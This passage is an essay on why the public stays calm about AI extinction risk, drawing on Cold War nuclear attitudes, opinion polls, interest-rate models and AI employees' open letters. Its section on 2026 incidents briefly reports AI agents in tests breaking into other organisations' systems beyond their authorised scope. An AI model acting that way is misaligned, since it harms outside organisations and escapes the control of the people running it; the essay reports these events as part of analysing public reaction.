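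Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, shows how strongly people can react to something close to home. Neighbours complain about the noise. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed, according to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same Americans. Their opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while their views on AI regulation and AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

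A data centre is visible and nearby, but people also have a better chance of stopping it. Residents can ask a council at a planning meeting to refuse permission, while few could name an official with the power to halt a training run at OpenAI. The difference could therefore reflect people's ability to act as much as their distance from the threat, or they may simply dislike noise more than an uncertain disaster.

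*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) also reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The magazine The Argument found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the two already most exposed to AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly.

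### The incidents of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested Jain's idea. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI later reported that on 20 July it had traced the attack to its own agents. At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, Hubinger gave his estimate, and Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for slower development.

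To measure the effect, pollsters would have had to ask the same question about catastrophe shortly before July, in August, in late September and again some months later. No series among these polls does this, and the closest ones cover AI's effects in general.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March) | 39% (June–July) |
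| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March) | 68% (June–July) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different (March) | 53% (September) |

Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack, so both of its readings are from the "before" period and show that opinion was steady through the spring. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was the highest since the question began in March, but the poll had only 1,277 respondents. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a three-point change. The August and September polls also both came after the July attack, so the rise between them is a better guide to the effect of the September warnings than to that of the attack. Quinnipiac's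 comparison covers the whole summer and shows almost no change.

Differences between polls can make the effect look much larger. In April, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and in September 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. But a threat to survival is less extreme than the end of the human race, particularly when the question is worded to include threats that AI "could potentially" pose. The polls also differed in how many people took no position: 18% told YouGov they were "not sure", while only 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Among those who took a position, the figures were 54% and 74%. The remaining 20-point gap might reflect the events of the summer, the wording or how each pollster finds its respondents, and separating these would require a repeated question.

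YouGov's own question did show a large change among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives stayed at about 45%. The incidents cannot explain all of this change, because the readings are three years apart. The pattern matches Engagious's finding about who believes the heads of AI companies. President Trump's support for fast development may also have played a part, since many people take their view of a new issue from the politicians they support.

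In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Despite news of the incidents, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

The reaction may have been modest partly because no ordinary person was visibly hurt. The agents broke into computer systems, and the companies described the breaches as testing failures that they were working to fix. Readers could take the breaches, like other near misses, as a warning or as reassurance. China's entry into the Korean War changed expectations of war far more, but American soldiers were dying there and the danger was obvious.

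In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry after the September warnings. It is too early to say whether these increases will last, because the September polls came within weeks of the warnings, and Cold War concern would also still have been high at that stage. Saad's late October results show at least that AI had not become one of American voters' top three issues, which were the economy, health care and Iran.

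### How far the nuclear pattern recurs

Public concern over AI most resembles Cold War concern over nuclear war in the low priority people give to a danger they consider real. Over a quarter of American voters think AI will probably end humanity, but almost none of them treat it as a leading issue. Large majorities want limits on AI, as they did on nuclear arms, but do not vote mainly on that issue.

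It is less clear that people believe in the danger but fail to worry about it. Many say they are concerned, though these polls can't show whether they worry about AI every day or only when asked. Their beliefs may also be too vague to warrant much worry. By the 1980s most Americans could picture nuclear war and expected to die in one, whereas a person who calls extinction from AI "likely" may have no idea how or when it would happen.

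Public concern about AI is also spread over many harms, and people worry most about those already happening. A worker who fears losing her job may support stricter rules on AI and oppose a data centre without thinking about extinction. Nuclear weapons gave people fewer everyday grievances, although fallout in milk was one.

People who trusted their leaders tended to be less distressed about nuclear war, but trust is a weaker explanation for calm about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so few of them can be relying on those leaders to control the danger.

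## Whether the Cold War comparison holds for AI

The Cold War is a reason to treat people's calm about AI as weak evidence that AI is safe. Many Americans thought a nuclear war had a fair chance of killing them, and later estimates suggest that they were not far wrong, but most of them still lived as if the risk were negligible. People who warn about AI can point to this when they are told, as they often are, that the danger can't be very serious because nearly everyone carries on as normal.

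How weak depends on how likely people are to stay calm in each case:

odds of danger after seeing the calm = odds before × P(calm if AI is dangerous) / P(calm if AI is safe)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and a 95% chance that people would be calm if it were safe. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that they would be calm about a real danger, their calm should lower her estimate of the danger to 5.5%. If she concludes from the Cold War that this chance is 90%, their calm should lower her estimate only to 9.5%. The 90% is a guess, because the Cold War is a single case and can show only that people are sometimes calm about a great danger, not how often.

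In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares people who fear AI to the RAND employees who, like Ellsberg, did not save for a pension. He thinks AI could well wipe out everything of value, but he advises his readers to live fairly normal lives and warns sceptics not to treat those lives as proof that nobody believes in the danger. Someone who thinks the world might end, but doesn't know when, still has good reason to go to work and see the dentist.

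### Normalcy bias

Some campaigners go further and call public calm a psychological failing. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, which wants a pause in AI development, attributes this calm partly to normalcy bias. This is the tendency to underestimate a disaster and expect life to go on as usual, and PauseAI says about 80% of people show signs of it during disasters. Its examples include people who do not take shelter from a tornado and survivors of the September 11 attacks who waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers. About 1,000 people in the towers stopped to shut down their computers or finish other office tasks.

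These were sudden emergencies in which the right response was fairly obvious, at least in hindsight. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about a danger that may build up over years and that people can't escape by leaving. Nobody seems to have measured a comparable figure for that kind of danger. Hesitation is also not always a bias. Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, so a person who looks out the window before going to the cellar is collecting useful information.

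PauseAI is more convincing when it says that people in an emergency ask around, hoping to hear that everything is fine. They could get that reassurance about AI if those who are worried keep quiet, as Macy thought many did about the bomb. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". But PauseAI also writes that most people first respond to the subject with ridicule, denial and disbelief. That is hard to reconcile with a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

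### The opposite lesson

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, cites the Cold War as a reason to stay calm. He wrote *You will be OK* for anxious young readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to end badly. He argues that if there is a probability X of doom that they can't control, they should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. He writes that Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of nuclear war "and they still went about their lives".

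Their lives mostly turned out well because the war never came, but that doesn't show that they had judged the danger correctly. If it had come, few people would have survived to regret saving for a pension. Still, Barak's advice doesn't depend on the war not happening. At an annual risk of 1%, the pension that Ellsberg declined was worth having, because he would probably live to collect it.

The same reasoning works for anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 20%. It works less well at 90%, but Mowshowitz recommends a mostly normal life even to people who think doom is very likely. He thinks that living as though there were no tomorrow quickly starts to feel empty, and that people who exhaust themselves or run up debts are less able to help.

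Several LessWrong readers objected to Barak's title, and he added a note saying that he was not promising anything. He thought a very good outcome was most likely, and that people should live day to day as if they would be OK. One commenter replied that an unlikely outcome can still deserve thought, since most people who avoid smoking would not have died of lung cancer even if they had smoked. Barak agreed that people should take sensible precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, and then stop thinking about the danger.

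A former hospice worker objected that telling worried people the experts have the risk under control could encourage denial, because the patients most at peace were usually those who had accepted that they were dying. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster soon might sensibly put family before career for a few years, and needs an honest estimate of the risk to make that choice. Barak thought the hospice comparison exaggerated the danger.

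Another commenter thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone, but had found that feeling the danger deeply made it harder to work on preventing it. By Fiske's measures, this person has a very bleak belief, stays calm deliberately and does a good deal about the risk, so calm alone doesn't show that someone is discounting a risk.

### How to live and what to spend

In the sharpest exchange under Barak's post, commenters disagreed about whether Cold War fatalism had done harm. Barak had written that nuclear war either happens or doesn't, and that people don't feel it if it doesn't. One commenter replied that preparation mattered enormously, because most people could have survived with fairly simple precautions. Others doubted this and asked how anyone would grow food during a nuclear winter or without phosphate fertiliser. The first commenter thought that most American food production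 would survive, and that the country already had six months to a year of food in stock and could have raised this to two or three years at little cost. In this commenter's view, the world had spent far too little on recovery, partly because people assumed they would all be either safe or dead.

Barak said that the government perhaps should have built the shelters and that ordinary citizens probably should have done more for disarmament. He still thought citizens would have been wise to live without constant fear.

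These positions are compatible, because a government's budget need not depend on how its citizens feel from day to day. Suppose a food reserve would save 20 million lives in a nuclear war, and the risk of war is 1% a year. The reserve would save an average of 200,000 lives a year, about four times the annual number of deaths on American roads in the 1970s. It would be worth a great deal of money even if nobody worried about the war.

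A similar calculation supports spending on AI safety. PauseAI points out that a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive equals 80 million expected deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction, concludes that society spends much too little on making AI safe. Its results are extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk, so they are better evidence that spending is too low than of how much it should rise. The money would have to go mostly towards prevention, because food reserves are useless if nobody survives. Even the commenter who wanted such reserves for nuclear war thought that AI was much closer to an all-or-nothing danger.

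Barak's advice to stop thinking about AI once one has done one's part poses a political difficulty. A driver can put on her seat belt and forget about accidents, but somebody had to campaign for the law that put belts in cars. If everyone follows the advice, politicians will hear little about AI unless "their part" includes pressuring governments. Barak tells his readers that they can and should do this, but the decline of the antinuclear movement after 1963 shows how easily such pressure stops.

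### Where the two dangers differ

Experts disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, whereas nobody seriously doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Barak notes that nobody can calculate how many people a superintelligent system would kill, because no such system exists. Some people are therefore calm about AI because they don't believe in the danger. They may be underestimating it, but they aren't disregarding a danger they believe in, as Fiske's respondents seemed to. People also judge risks by how easily they can recall examples, and this favours calm about AI more than it did about nuclear war, because AI has caused no disaster like Hiroshima. Many films show robots killing people, but PauseAI complains that the heroes usually win.

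A nuclear war would probably begin with a leader's order, even if the order was a response to a false alarm. Citizens had an enemy to fear, and could hope that deterrence would restrain him. In the disasters that worry AI researchers most, people lose control of a system, and the result may be one that nobody wanted. People tend to dread hazards they see as uncontrollable, so they should dread AI more when they think about it. But a disaster without a villain is harder to picture, so it may come to mind less often. In a Quinnipiac poll, Americans were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own.

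Time discounting explains little of the calm during the Cold War, but it could explain more of the calm about AI, because a dangerous system might be two years away or forty, or might never come. AI may also be harder to forget, because many people use it at work every day, whereas most people had no contact with missiles beyond reading about them. Attention to AI should therefore fade less than attention to nuclear war did after the test ban, although people who have just lost their jobs to AI will probably worry about paying rent before they worry about extinction.

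Many people thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, but they didn't use them for everyday tasks, as people now use AI. This usefulness should make AI seem safer, because people who like a technology tend to judge its risks lower. People also base their sense of danger on experience, and every harmless conversation with a chatbot adds to the experience that reassures them. But the benefits can also be a good reason to accept some risk, as a patient accepts the risk of surgery, so a person who wants AI development to continue may have weighed the danger properly.

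Most of these differences would make people calmer about AI whether or not it was dangerous, so their calm is even weaker evidence of safety than the Cold War alone would suggest. Their calm is also harder to criticise, because more of it could come from honest doubt or a reasonable wish for AI's benefits.

### What interest rates say about AI

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so their behaviour might reveal more than opinion polls do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone who expects transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) has less reason to save. Savings are useless if AI kills everyone, as in Slemrod's model of nuclear war, and unnecessary if it makes everyone rich. People who expected either outcome would save less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates.

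Their formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. The discount rate ρ covers both impatience and the chance of dying. Chow and colleagues' example uses 1% for ρ and 1 for σ. The table uses the same values, with the yearly risk of extinction added to ρ.

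| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no danger from AI | 3% |
| The same growth, with a 5% chance of extinction within ten years | 3.5% |
| The same growth, with a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 4% |
| The same growth, with a 50% chance of extinction within ten years | 9.7% |
| 30% growth and no danger from AI | 31% |

At the end of 2022, the thirty-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong, in which case investors could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most things people can. It called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds with AGI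 being developed in the next 20 years". But a one-year rate depends on what investors expect in the coming year, so it is very weak evidence about the other nineteen.

The table shows that interest rates are a much better test for expectations of rapid growth than for fear of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, roughly what Hubinger at Anthropic believes, would add only about one percentage point to rates. Even with no extinction risk, the formula gives a rate 1.4 points higher than the actual rate at the end of 2022, so its error is larger than the effect. Low rates are some evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but they can't show that investors thought AI was safe.

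There is better evidence that people save less when they personally expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. According to research cited by Chow and colleagues, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups faced a definite danger that they had reason to think applied to them. Few people think of AI that way, so even those who say extinction is likely may not change their plans.

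Critics have given several reasons why expecting AI might not reduce saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods, such as a cure for dementia, a dollar may be worth more later, which is a reason to save it. People who fear a disaster that they would survive may also save more as a precaution. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds that people may compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, if wealth then determines how much AI labour each household controls. In his model, however, this competition raises interest rates before AI arrives.

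Mowshowitz doubts that people worried about AI can do much with the bond market. If someone who expects the world to end takes out a loan due in 2033, it helps her only if the world ends before then, and ruins her if it doesn't. Betting on higher interest rates pays off only if other investors come to share her worry while there is still time to enjoy the profit.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how US government bonds responded to 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates on the bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite if each release made investors think transformative AI was closer.

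Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that an earlier version of the study put the total fall at 1.5 percentage points for releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the version of the theory used there, investors would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by three percentage points. Their estimate would have to have started at 3% a year or more, which is hard to believe of investors who were lending for thirty years at 1.6%.

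Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify. Rates fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around 24 closed releases but rose by about as much around 23 open ones, leaving almost no effect overall. Since the two kinds of model use similar technology, it would be odd if one made doom seem less likely and the other more likely. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron offer another explanation, that good news about AI lowers government bond rates.

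Future rises in interest rates will be no easier to interpret. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a central banker who expects AI to raise rates because companies will borrow to invest in it, a reason unrelated to extinction. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real rates jumped after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the war with Iran. Even if investors did expect transformative AI, we could not tell from a high rate whether they expected economic growth or extinction.

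### What AI researchers do

A few people in the field have talked about their own savings. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, then in his late twenties, told Marketplace that he was not paying into his 401(k), an American retirement account with penalties for early withdrawal (*How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*). He thought the long-term risk of catastrophe was "pretty substantial" and wanted access to his money. When Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI, he wrote that he couldn't think about how much to save for retirement without wondering, "Will humanity even make it to that point?" (Fortune, 2025).

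These are anecdotes, and they are ambiguous. Hendrycks wanted access to his money, which doesn't necessarily mean he wanted to spend it while he could. Elon Musk has also predicted that people won't need to save for retirement, but because he expects AI to make everything abundant (Schrager, 2026, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*). Someone who doesn't save for retirement could therefore be either optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

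A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston shows that beliefs are hard to infer from saving even when the danger is as ordinary as losing a job. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*). A cautious worker would normally save more, but the researchers suspect that some of those who feared for their jobs were already short of money.

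AI employees have been clearer about their concern in public. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By early August it had 1,324 signatures. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

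The signatories went on building AI. That could mean they were less worried than they claimed, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives another explanation. A company that stops alone loses business while its competitors carry on, so the danger hardly falls. All of them might prefer a joint slowdown and still race. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Marks, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, similarly wrote in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees are more concerned.

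This resembles Fiske's defence of the citizen who did not campaign because she could not make a difference. The defence is weaker for Amodei because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and the head of one has far more influence than a voter. The belief is also convenient for people whose salaries depend on continuing. And signing a letter is easy, especially when more than a thousand colleagues and some of the bosses have signed it too. Still, the letter makes it hard to argue that AI must be safe because the people who build it aren't worried.

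Marks's remark about senior staff is one employee's impression, and companies do not hire at random. A LessWrong commenter suspected that AI companies attract unusually optimistic people, which would make concern among their staff more telling. But some companies recruit people for their concern about safety, and these employees would have been alarmed wherever they worked.

### What a charge of bias can prove

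If PauseAI is right that most people would ignore AI even if it were about to kill them, their calm would not be evidence either way about the danger, because they would ignore a harmless technology too. In the formula at the start of this section, the two probabilities would be equal, and an initial estimate of 10% would stay at 10%. Calm would be evidence of danger only if people were calmer about real dangers than about imaginary ones, which nobody claims.

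Sceptics can just as easily accuse people who worry about AI of bias. Frightening films make disasters easy to imagine, some people earn their living by studying AI risk, and friends can talk each other into false beliefs. Mowshowitz remembers an earlier episode in which people he knew made bad decisions because of a mistaken belief they had picked up from those around them, and asks his readers to consider whether it is happening again. PauseAI says people dismiss the warnings as hype or the work of a cult because those explanations are comforting. Even if both sides are right about each other's motives, that doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

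Finding a bias is useful when it shows that someone has not examined the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, took years to accept that his work might be dangerous. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he says, "I didn't want to think too much about it." His reluctance was a good reason to look at the arguments again, but it was not evidence for or against them.

People had good reason to fear nuclear war because they knew what the weapons could do and that governments were ready to use them. The case for fearing AI needs similar evidence about what AI systems can do, what they try to do and whether anyone can stop them. Marks offered some when he wrote that researchers have no reliable way to make AI systems behave as intended, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Other researchers can test that claim on the systems themselves, whether or not the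 public is afraid.
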